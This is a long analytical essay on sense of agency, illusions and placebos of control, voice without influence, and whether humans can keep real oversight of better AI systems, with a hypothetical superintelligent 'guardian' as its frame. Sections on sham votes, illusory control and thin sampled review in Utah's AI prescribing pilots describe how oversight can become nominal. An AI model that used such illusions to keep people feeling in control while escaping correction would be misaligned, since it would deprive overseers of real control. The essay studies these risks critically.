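Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, looked for the point at which the feeling gives way. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar while a computer corrected part of their error. If *t* is the centre of the bar, *u* is where the person's own steering would have put the cursor, and *a* is the level of automation, the cursor appeared at

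*t* + (1 − *a*) × (*u* − *t*).

With 90% automation, a person whose steering was 100 pixels off would see the cursor only 10 pixels off. Moving the joystick also had only a tenth of its normal effect. In some trials the computer instead exaggerated people's errors, which the table shows as negative automation.

| Automation | Effect of the joystick, compared with normal | Felt control, compared with no automation |
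|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166% | Lower |
| −33% | 133% | No clear difference |
| 33% | 67% | Higher |
| 66% | 34% | No clear difference |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20%, 15% and 10% | No clear difference |
| 95% | 5% | Lower |
| 100% | 0% | Lower |

People's sense of control didn't match how much their joystick movements affected the cursor. When the computer exaggerated their errors by 66%, each movement shifted the cursor further than usual, but people felt less in control because the cursor kept missing. When the computer removed a third of their error, they felt more in control even though they had less influence. When it removed 95% or more of the error, they rated their performance higher than without help but their control lower. Ueda and colleagues think the cursor's path then differed so much from what people expected that they could no longer attribute it to their own steering.

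So people may need very little real influence to keep their sense of agency, but the 90% figure depends on the experiment's design. Participants didn't know about the automation, and the researchers hid the cursor for the first five seconds of each trial so that people wouldn't see it move oddly. Participants also had to keep the joystick moving, because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. And with 30 people, a finding of "no clear difference" does not rule out a small loss. Ueda and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold might differ in other settings. They suggest that someone steering a tanker might still feel in control at even higher levels of automation, because it is so hard to predict how the ship should respond.

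The flight simulator may have given such different results because its users could see exactly which steps the computer had taken over, and because they made a few separate decisions instead of steering continuously. The kind of help may matter too. Pagliari and colleagues describe a semi-automatic machine that blended the operator's movements with an ideal path. This improved the operator's performance and preserved the sense of agency, but the sense of agency fell sharply when the machine delivered the end result instead of guiding the path. An AI that fixes a clumsy sentence as someone writes may therefore leave the writer feeling like the author, while one that produces the finished letter may not.

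### Announcing what the machine will do

A machine that acts alone can still tell people what it is about to do. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of such messages in two experiments with an aircraft supervision task, reported in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. The messages made people more willing to accept the system's actions and improved their performance. Pagliari and colleagues, who discuss this work, report that the messages also increased people's sense of control.

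Other experiments had similar results. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), people who received more information about a system's decision had a stronger sense of agency and more confidence in the decision. Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction*, simulated a self-driving car and found the strongest signs of agency on an indirect measure when the car explained both its immediate and its longer-term aims, for example that it was changing lanes to take the next exit.

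These announcements probably helped because they let people predict what would happen, and a correct prediction is one source of a sense of agency. They gave people no new power over the machine. A guardian could easily announce its plans if it worked openly, but not if it were hidden. But people who felt more in control as a result might only be less surprised by what it does.

People can feel more in control when something responds to their action, even if the action doesn't affect the outcome. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) asked people to stop a moving circle by pressing a key, and warned them that it would sometimes stop by itself. In 86% of trials, the key had no effect on where the circle stopped. People felt more in control in these trials if the circle flashed when they pressed the key, so the flash worked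 much like a button that does nothing.

### A partner that could step in

Someone living under an open guardian would know that it could intervene at any moment, even when it didn't. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) tested a small version of this situation in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*. People had to stop a growing circle before it turned red, and the later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes a virtual partner called Bobby could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program set to step in on 30% of trials, and only when the circle was large.

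The researchers analysed only the trials in which people stopped the circle themselves, and people still felt less in control when Bobby could have acted. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating fell from 68.7 to 63.5 in the first experiment (123 people) and from 71.6 to 62.0 in the second (102 people). When Bobby only watched, the average was 69.7, which wasn't clearly different from working alone. This suggests that Bobby's ability to intervene, rather than its presence, lowered people's sense of control.

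If this holds for guardians, an open one that rarely intervened could, unlike a hidden one, still weaken people's feeling of control over things they did by themselves. But the loss was modest, and Bobby intervened far more often than such a guardian would. A rating well above the minimum also doesn't show that someone had any control, because people in the first experiment gave an average rating of 32 when they had merely watched the circle stop by itself.

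The indirect measure changed in the opposite direction from the ratings. People held down a key for as long as they thought had passed between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour. In the first experiment, they held it for 98% of the true time when alone and 91% when Bobby could act. In the second, the figures were 89% and 84%. Researchers usually interpret shorter estimates as a stronger sense of agency, which would mean people felt more agency with Bobby. The evidence for this difference is much weaker than the evidence for the fall in ratings, but it raises the question of what intentional binding measures.

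### Agency or just cause and effect?

Critics argue that binding comes from seeing one event cause another, whether or not anyone intended it. Le and colleagues summarize the dispute. Buehner in 2012 and Kirsch and colleagues in 2019 found binding in causal sequences with no intentional action. Suzuki and colleagues found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements, although Wiesing and Zimmermann later reported the contrary.

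The original comparison between key presses and twitches can't settle this, because the twitch was involuntary and also didn't appear to cause the tone. Either difference could explain why binding disappeared. Defenders of the measure, including Scott and colleagues, reply that binding is still a valid sign of agency in voluntary action if researchers carefully control for causation. Researchers can compare an action with an unintended event that causes the same result, and attribute any extra binding to intention.

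This reply is reasonable, but it protects only experiments that include such a comparison. Coyle's finding about computer-assisted pointing is the most vulnerable because it rests on time estimates alone. In the flight simulator, people's ratings matched their time estimates, so the conclusion holds even without binding. The dispute doesn't affect Wen and Ueda's results because they used only ratings. The exact number of milliseconds deserves little weight in any case, since Ivanof (2021) found that changing the speed or size of the clock changes how much binding people show.

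Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect how much responsibility people consciously give themselves, while binding reflects how strongly their minds link an action to its effect. If so, ratings are the better guide to whether a guardian would leave people feeling in charge, because people accept or resent an arrangement based on what they consciously think of it.

### From steering a dot to having a say

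Both kinds of measure concern actions that last seconds. In a review of research on computer use, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found that writers use "agency" for very different things, from the unspoken sense that our actions produce results to the material influence we have on a situation. The automation experiments show that someone whose joystick has a tenth of its normal effect may feel as much in control as ever, so feeling in control is poor evidence of having control.

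Designers can exploit this gap for good reasons. Pagliari and colleagues note that illusions of control are common when people work with machines, and that these illusions can keep an operator alert enough to take over in an emergency. They also say that creating them raises obvious ethical questions. A guardian could create the same illusions, but this justification would be weaker because it would have far less need for an alert operator.

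The experiments also didn't involve conflicting goals, which are what make control matter in politics. Wen's students all wanted the dot to reach the square, and the computer blocked only commands that would have moved it away. If a student had wanted to steer the dot somewhere else, the computer would have been working against them. A guardian that quietly corrected a badly drafted law would be helping voters get what they wanted, but if it overturned a law they had knowingly chosen, better performance by the guardian's standards might only make them angrier.

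The results of a vote may take years to appear, and by then nobody can easily tell what caused them. Ueda's remark about tankers suggests that people might then feel in control even if they had hardly any influence, as long as things went well. But longer delays weakened felt control in Wen's and Oishi's experiments, so people might feel little control over delayed results even when they had a lot of influence.

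A woman who lost the right to vote would still feel that she was the one steering her car and typing her letters. Her agency ratings and millisecond timing measurements could stay the same even though she had lost her say in how she was governed.

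## Does control still satisfy people when it changes nothing?

Control that changes nothing can comfort people who believe it works, especially when they are frightened or in pain. It adds less to everyday satisfaction than psychologists once thought. People who know their opinion can't change a decision may still find the decision fairer because someone listened to them, but they may also resent being asked.

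A guardian that was open with people could hardly present a useless vote as a real one, so any say it gave them would have to satisfy them even though they knew how little it changed. Psychologists have studied false beliefs about control for more than fifty years, but have done much less work on control that people know has no effect.

### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success higher than the odds justify. She predicted that people would have this illusion in games of pure chance that resembled games of skill, for example by letting players choose, compete or become familiar with the materials.

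In the best-known experiment, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with a picture of a football player on each. Twenty-seven workers chose their ticket, and 26 took the one the experimenter gave them. Before the draw, the experimenter asked what they would sell it for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, while the others wanted $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Those who had chosen were also twice as likely to refuse to sell.

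A high asking price doesn't prove that someone expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion* that the choosers may have liked the player on their ticket, or dreaded selling a ticket they had picked and then seeing it win. The result has also been hard to repeat. Kühberger, Perner and colleagues tried four times to reproduce the findings of Langer and a later team and failed each time, according to their 1995 article, quoted in the blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

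Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect to be robust when they began their 17 experiments, with 10,825 people. In the first seven, people either picked their own numbers or colours in a lottery or had a computer pick for them. Those who picked their own were no more confident of winning and, where they could bet, didn't bet more. In one lottery, both groups bet an average of 21 cents out of 50. In a laboratory experiment with chocolates that looked alike, people who chose one enjoyed it about as much as people who were given one (7.1 and 7.0 out of 9).

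Choice did matter when it gave people effective control. When six lottery numbers all had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so that choosers could pick a good number, they bet 25 cents and non-choosers bet 20. Labels on the chocolates made a bigger difference. Choosers expected their satisfaction to be 7.8 with labels and 6.4 without, while people who couldn't choose expected about 6 either way.

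Something like Langer's illusion did appear when people estimated the chance that their box contained a prize. With three identical boxes, choosers put it at 35.6% on average and non-choosers at 32.1%. But a gap like this can arise without choice changing anyone's mind. Suppose one person in five believes from the start that the middle box has a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, while everyone else gives each box a third. If people choose, all the believers take the middle box, and the average estimate is

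0.8 × 33.3% + 0.2 × 50% = 36.7%.

If a computer hands out the boxes at random, the believers get the middle one only a third of the time, and the average estimated chance of winning is 33.3%. To separate the two explanations, Klusowski and colleagues compared the chance that choosers and non-choosers gave to whichever box they thought best. If choosing had created an illusion, choosers should have given a higher figure. They didn't in any of the first four experiments that allowed the comparison, and most people in those four said their box was exactly as likely to win as chance would suggest. The researchers then ran two more experiments designed to test this, and concluded that choice reflects beliefs people already hold.

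Economists have also found little evidence of an illusion of control. *Click'n'Roll* used real incentives to test two kinds of control, over how a lottery is resolved and over which lottery to play, and found no evidence of the illusion in either.

The illusion of control seems stronger when people have been winning. Langer and Roth reported in 1975 that people who had an early run of correct guesses about coin tosses thought they were better at guessing than people whose correct guesses came later. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2023) repeated the experiment online and found a smaller effect. This fits the joystick experiments, where people judged their control partly by how well they were doing. If a guardian held sham votes, the voting alone might therefore convince few people that they had control, but after many good years voters might start to credit their own choices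 for the results.

### Dials and buttons that ease distress

False beliefs about control have had clearer effects when people face something unpleasant, which they have a stronger reason to want to control. In 1970, Geer, Davison and Gatchel asked 40 people to react as fast as they could to the start of each of ten six-second electric shocks. The researchers then told half of them that quicker reactions would shorten the remaining shocks, and told the rest only that the remaining shocks would be shorter. Those shocks all lasted three seconds, however quickly people reacted.

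The people who wrongly believed they were in control showed fewer spontaneous jumps in skin conductance, a sign of stress, and smaller jumps when a shock began. The comparison is good because both groups received the same shocks and expected them to get shorter. But the shocks did get shorter, as the researchers had promised, so nobody had any reason to doubt their own influence.

Sanderson, Rapee and Barlow (1989) had 20 patients with panic disorder breathe air containing 5.5% carbon dioxide for 15 minutes, which can bring on a panic attack. The researchers told them that whenever a light came on, they could reduce the carbon dioxide by turning a dial on their chair, but the dial did nothing. For ten patients the light stayed on throughout, and for the other ten it never came on. Eight of the ten patients without the light had a panic attack, compared with two of the ten who thought they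 could use the dial.

The study had only ten patients in each group, so the size of this effect is very uncertain, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. Later work with a stronger dose, 20% carbon dioxide, also gave promising results. A patient who never turned the dial could not find out that it did nothing, and one who turned it while panicking might have felt worse than with no dial at all.

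In research reported in their 1972 book, *Urban Stress*, David Glass and Jerome Singer had people work through bursts of loud, unpredictable noise. Some had a button they could press to end the noise, though the experimenter said it would be better if they didn't. Those who never pressed it heard just as much noise as people without a button, but afterwards they persisted longer with unsolvable puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes.

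Writers often mention this button alongside the dead dial, but Glass and Singer's participants had a working button they chose not to press, while the patients' dial did nothing, without their knowing. *Controllability and Human Stress*, a review of early research, concluded that people are less aroused while waiting for an unpleasant event if they can control it, even compared with people who can predict it equally well but can't control it. Control that people never use seemed to have the same benefit. The review also noted weak methods and gaps in the data.

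This suggests that a guardian has an alternative to deceiving people. It could give them a working emergency stop for some of its activities and expect them to use it rarely. The stop would give people effective control, and they could know the truth about it and still take comfort in it.

### A slider that shuffles the feed

Users can't easily check what many software settings do. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in their Twitter feed were. Some sliders worked, while others showed posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked.

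When the feed didn't match their expectations, users often blamed themselves. People given a sham vote might also blame their own choices for results they never influenced.

The effect on satisfaction has not replicated well. In the original study, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of that study with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with no setting, a working slider or a placebo. The largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on the same scale. A follow-up with 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds also found hardly any difference.

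The average effect was small partly because only 28% of the people with a placebo slider used it. Using it raised their estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, with a similarly small rise in satisfaction. People who left the slider alone were no more satisfied than people without one. In the follow-up, they felt more in control but didn't like the feed any better. An unused slider therefore helped people less than Glass and Singer's unused button, perhaps because a dull feed is much easier to bear than loud noise.

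The original placebo may also have had some real use. Vaccaro's feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new posts even when it selected them at random. In the repeat experiment, people could scroll for more posts with or without a slider. If this explains the difference, people in the earlier study were pleased partly because the placebo gave them real control over when they saw new posts.

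Hsu and colleagues think people's expectations best explain the small effect that remained. People who expect a setting to improve the feed are more likely to use it, and may then notice posts that seem to confirm it worked. Bad news about settings can therefore weaken the effect. Facebook once offered a setting to limit data sharing to "Friends Only" but still passed data to outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed. Hsu and colleagues warn that distrust may even produce a "nocebo" effect, the reverse of a placebo, in which people expect so little of settings that working ones do less for them.

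### Being heard after the decision

A guardian that refused to deceive people could still ask for their opinions. Psychologists use the term "voice" for a chance to give one's view to whoever decides, whether or not it influences the decision. In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested whether people value voice even when it comes too late to affect the decision. They asked 179 students to draw up class timetables, with a target set by the experimenter. Some students gave their views before the experimenter settled on a target. Others were first told the target and that it was final, then gave their views. The rest were not asked for their views.

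Students thought the procedure was fairest when they could speak before the target was set. But they also thought it was fairer to speak afterwards than not at all, although they knew that nothing they said then would change the target. Feeling in control of the decision explained some of the benefit of having a voice, but not all of it. Perhaps the students took the invitation to speak as a sign that the experimenter respected them.

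This is probably the best evidence that people can value having a say even when they know it will change nothing. But the task was short, very little was at stake, and the students rated fairness, which is only part of what would make a guardian bearable. A man who loses his home to one of the guardian's building projects might agree that it heard him out politely and still hate living under it.

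Having the chance to speak may matter more than speaking. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 undergraduates, having an opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought a procedure was, but using it didn't. People were more likely to speak up if they thought it would make a difference. A guardian might therefore find that few people used a consultation they were glad to have, and it would be a mistake to abolish it just because turnout was low.

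Having a voice doesn't fully replace the power to decide. *The effects of participation and feedback favorability on perceptions of fairness* reports an experiment in which groups of five worked on problems with varying amounts of control, from none to control over both the discussion and the decision. Among people told that their group had done well, those who controlled the decision tended to see the procedure as fairer than those who had only a voice did.

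### Being asked and then ignored

Giving people a say can also raise hopes that the decision then fails to meet. The psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people who had a say are more dissatisfied with a bad outcome than people who had none. In an experiment they published in 1979, the effect appeared when people learned that others also thought the outcome was unfair. In *Elaborating Procedural Fairness* (1996), Folger, Cropanzano and colleagues acknowledged that conflicting results had cast doubt on whether having a say makes people feel fairly treated.

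The frustration effect is a particular danger for a guardian that rules over many people. A student in a laboratory usually faces an unwelcome decision alone, but people who dislike a guardian's ruling could quickly find thousands of others who had also objected without success.

Workplace researchers use the term "pseudo-voice" for asking employees for their opinions with no intention of considering them. At a Dutch healthcare organisation, 137 employees rated how much of a say they had, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict their team had. Employees with more of a say generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager disregarded their input. Those who spoke up less reported more conflict.

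The benefits of having a say seemed to fade quickly as employees felt more ignored. Employees rated how much their manager disregarded them on a scale from 1 to 7. Having a say was linked to less conflict, through employees speaking up, only among those who gave a rating of about 2.5 or lower. But few employees gave much higher ratings, so any benefit among those who felt more ignored would have been hard to detect.

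The survey can't show what caused what, since conflict might also have made people keep quiet. Its evidence that pseudo-voice loses the benefits of a real say is stronger than its evidence that pseudo-voice leaves people worse off than not being asked at all. The managers rated themselves slightly worse for disregarding input (2.5) than their staff rated them (2.1). Pseudo-voice may do little harm while employees don't notice it, but an open guardian couldn't count on people not noticing.

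These findings seem to conflict with the students' approval of speaking after the decision. This may be because the experimenter told the students that the target was final, whereas a manager who offers pseudo-voice pretends the decision is still open. If people mainly resent the pretence, a guardian could avoid much of the resentment by saying in advance which decisions people could influence. However, this compares a laboratory with a workplace, and the employees had far more to lose than the students did.

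### Small choices in a nursing home

A nursing home resembles a guardianship more than a laboratory does, because a well-meaning institution runs most of the residents' lives, often knows more than they do about their medical needs, and is hard to leave. In 1976, Langer and Judith Rodin published an experiment with 91 residents on two floors of a home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told residents how much they could decide for themselves. They could arrange their rooms as they liked, choose which of two nights to see a film, and pick a plant to look after. On the other floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were there to make residents happy. Those residents also saw a film and received a plant, but the staff chose the night and watered the plant.

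Three weeks later, the researchers judged that 93% of the residents they assessed from the first floor had improved overall, compared with 21% from the second. The choices were modest, but they had real effects. A woman who picked the Thursday film saw it on Thursday, and her plant might die if she forgot to water it. She still had almost no control over how the home was run.

A follow-up 18 months later found that 7 of the 47 residents on the floor with more choice had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the other floor (30%). Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as statistically significant, but in 1978 they published a correction because they had miscalculated the test. If choice had no effect on survival, a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

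Even that calculation treats each resident as an independent case. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two conditions, so a better nurse or a winter infection on one floor could have affected many residents at once. The experiment also combined the choices with an encouraging talk and a plant to care for, and any of these might have helped. The difference in deaths is weak evidence that small choices and responsibilities prolong life, but the improvement after three weeks is reasonable evidence that they can raise people's spirits.

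In an experiment published in 1976, Richard Schulz separated the effect of control from that of predictability. Students visited residents of a retirement home over two months. Of the 40 residents, some decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, some couldn't decide but knew when to expect the visitor, some received unannounced visits, and the rest had no visits. Residents who controlled the visits and residents who only knew when to expect them both did better in health and mood than the other two groups, so control didn't seem to add any benefit beyond predictability.

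This matches the finding that people feel more in control of an automated system when it announces its plans. A guardian might therefore improve people's wellbeing nearly as much by giving them a reliable timetable as by giving them a vote. But Schulz had only about ten people in each group, too few to rule out a moderate extra benefit from control. Most residents would also welcome a visit from a friendly student, so they had little need to refuse it.

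Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported in 1978 that after the visits ended, the residents who had benefited from controlling or predicting them declined sharply, while the others stayed much the same. Losing the visits can't fully explain this, because residents who had received unannounced visits lost them too. Perhaps the residents who had been able to plan around their visitors felt the loss more. Langer and Rodin's residents could keep arranging their rooms and tending their plants after the researchers left, which may be why their gains lasted longer.

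The decline suggests that if a guardian gave people a small say to help them through the early years and then removed it as unnecessary, they might end up worse off than people who had never had one. The samples were tiny and the residents were old and frail, but a guardian can easily avoid the risk by offering only choices it means to keep.

### If people know the control is a sham

No published experiment appears to have given people a control over a better algorithm and told them that the control did nothing. A button in Hsu and colleagues' experiment comes close. It was labeled "Swap first two threads" and did exactly that, so anyone could see how little it changed. The researchers included it to test whether people enjoy clicking for its own sake. Of the 150 people who had the button, 43 used it, and the button made no practical difference to how much people liked the feed.

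This counts against the idea that any control at all is enough to satisfy people. It also makes the 2-percentile limit in the forecasting experiments seem less trivial, because people there could hope that a small correction would make the forecast more accurate, whereas people had little reason to care which of two posts came first. They would presumably care just as little about a vote on the colour of the guardian's official letters.

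The evidence from medicine is more encouraging for a guardian that tells people their control changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues note that some placebos help patients even when the doctor tells them what they are taking. Conditioning may be one reason. If patients repeatedly take an immune-suppressing drug with an inactive drink, the drink alone can later have some of the same effect, even when they know it is inactive. Similarly, people who had voted for decades in elections that mattered might still find voting comforting after it stopped changing anything. If so, the comfort could fade as that generation died, and their grandchildren might see no point in voting.

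A nominal say would therefore be most likely to satisfy people under an open guardian if it gave them a way to be heard. The guardian should ask before it decides, show that it has considered the answers and avoid exaggerating their influence. Small choices over daily life could also help if they concerned things people cared about and the guardian never withdrew them. A dial that does nothing would be of little use, since it seems to calm people only if they trust it. These conditions come from studies of unequal quality, none of which involved a decision-maker vastly more capable than the people it consulted.

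A superintelligence might find it especially hard to convince people that it was listening. A machine operator in a textile printing factory once complained that management had always settled everything before asking for anyone's opinion. A superintelligence able to predict what each person would say could also settle everything before asking, every time, even if it had given the predicted opinions full weight. People would have to take its word that those opinions had counted.

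## Does a real power to overrule a better system last in practice?

People can keep a real power to overrule a better system for as long as the law lets them, but the power tends to do less good as the system improves. People who overrule it freely usually get worse results. Those who notice this have good reason to stop, but if they do, they may lose the skill and attention they would need when the system fails. The power remains useful mainly where people know something the system doesn't.

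Even an emergency stop on a guardian would protect people only if they could tell when to use it.

### Why good systems are hard to correct

Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *a* of them right. A reviewer sees each decision and can reverse it. She catches a share *h* of the system's mistakes, but she also wrongly reverses a share *f* of its correct decisions. Her reversals change the share of correct decisions by

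*h* × (1 − *a*) − *f* × *a*.

This is a gain only if *h* ÷ *f* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). When the system is right 80% of the time, she has to be more than 4 times as likely to reverse a mistake as a correct decision. When it is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. The table shows the results if she reverses 80% of mistakes and 5% of correct decisions.

| System alone | System with the reviewer |
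|---|---|
| 80% right | 92% right |
| 90% right | 93.5% right |
| 95% right | 94.3% right |
| 99% right | 94.9% right |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. She starts to do harm because a better system gives her fewer mistakes to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. With the best system, she can either keep reversing decisions and make the results worse, or sensibly approve everything and never use her power to overrule. Limiting the size of her changes would cap the harm from needless corrections, but it would also stop her from correcting a large error.

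The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If one of the system's rare mistakes could kill thousands of people, catching it would justify many needless reversals.

### When people have the last word

Most experiments on people working with AI give the person the final decision. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person decided after seeing the AI's output. They compared each combination with whichever was better alone, the human or the AI. They measured the difference in Hedges' g, which is close to Cohen's d, and a negative value means the combination did worse.

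On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the stronger of the two working alone (−0.23). The loss was larger where the AI was better than the human (−0.54). The combinations did do better than people working alone (0.64).

In one of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone they were right 55% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and then decided for themselves were right 69% of the time, which was 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone. Showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence, which many designers hope will help, made no significant difference across the set of experiments.

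Results varied widely, and the experiments mostly tested AI systems that are now old. People still overrule newer systems that perform better than they do. The chip traders in *Choose Your Agent* (2026) often changed or ignored an AI's offers that were better than their own.

Judges do something similar with much more at stake. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to break the conditions of pretrial release, and a judge decides whether to follow its recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in one US city. The cases date from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

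Comparing judges' decisions with an algorithm's is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Using statistical methods they developed to address this problem, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most were no more accurate than if they had chosen which cases to overrule at random.

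The comparison covers only predictions of misconduct, and a judge may have other reasons for a decision. A mother who would lose her home if detained for a month might deserve release even if her risk score is high. But a judge who overrules the algorithm because he thinks he can predict better is mistaken nine times out of ten.

### Approving by default

Other judges rely on the algorithm more than its accuracy alone would explain. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. The results fit the idea that following the recommendation protects judges from some of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

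People also defer when they never learn how their decisions turned out. Jones and colleagues found that, without feedback, students followed an unreliable AI assistant as readily as a reliable one. A bail judge similarly lacks feedback on every defendant he detains.

Long periods of approval may also weaken the ability to disagree. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens to the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave abnormal conditions to the operators, who then have little to do until something goes wrong and they face the hardest part of the job. By then their manual skills have faded from disuse. They have probably also stopped paying attention, since even a well-motivated person can't watch a screen for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

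Bainbridge also argued that if engineers install a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do it faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that these problems remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

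A Polish study offers recent evidence of fading skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in four centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the aid, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% a few months after. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the aid caused it, the doctors had become worse at finding growths themselves, which they would need to do to notice the aid's mistakes. In the earlier formula, *h* would have fallen while *a* stayed the same.

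### Fewer checks on purpose

Utah is deliberately reducing human review of AI in stages. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the AI can write a first prescription within about 15 minutes. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement.

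Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the details. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently check every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample every month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a human. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious harm to patients, and the state's written approval.

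In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said that oversight will become less rigorous after the second stage. He also said the company had tested the AI on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Human clinicians still handle treatments that don't go on the skin.

Unlike checking every prescription, checking a 10% sample would give the doctors control over the system without much control over any one decision. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are wrong in a way that nobody reports. The chance that the sample misses all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Over a year there would be 60 wrong prescriptions, and the chance of missing them all would be about 0.2%. The doctors would therefore probably find out that the AI was making this kind of mistake, but too late for most of the patients affected.

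This can be a sensible trade. Acne creams carry little risk, and Fadul points out that dermatologists who see fewer routine acne cases have more time for melanoma. The trade also avoids Bainbridge's problem of asking someone to monitor a long run of correct answers.

The weak point is the 95% target. A doctor who checks a finished prescription may agree with it because it is right or because approving it is easy, and the agreement rate can't distinguish between the two. The pilot would be more informative if some doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's, or if the company included a few prescriptions it knew to be wrong and counted how many the doctors caught.

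Another Utah pilot suggests that reviewers don't approve everything. The company Doctronic uses an AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, when the AI recommended a renewal, the first doctor agreed 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the renewals, so the second sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes.

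The doctors also judged that the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it had refused to renew on clinical grounds. The company can respond by adjusting the AI to approve more. The sample was small, the doctors were Doctronic's own, and the state has begun an independent review. Still, people noticed a fault in the system and got its makers to consider a change, which achieves more than overruling one renewal.

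A third Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, covers psychiatric drugs and sets higher targets. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors check the first 250 renewals before they are issued, and their agreement rate must exceed 98%. Doctors then review the next 1,000 after they are issued, and the rate must exceed 99% before the company moves to monthly random samples.

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that designs like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

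### Oversight on paper

Continuous review can also be of little use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for a human to supervise an algorithm or make the final decision. Green argues that these policies rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's errors, which research shows they mostly can't do. The requirement also does harm, because an agency can defend a faulty or unfair algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on its decisions, even if that official never catches an error.

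Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's case.

The official who signs also becomes a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human in an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although they had been working with misleading instruments. A guardian that asked citizens to approve every plan could likewise make them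 answerable for plans they had no means of checking.

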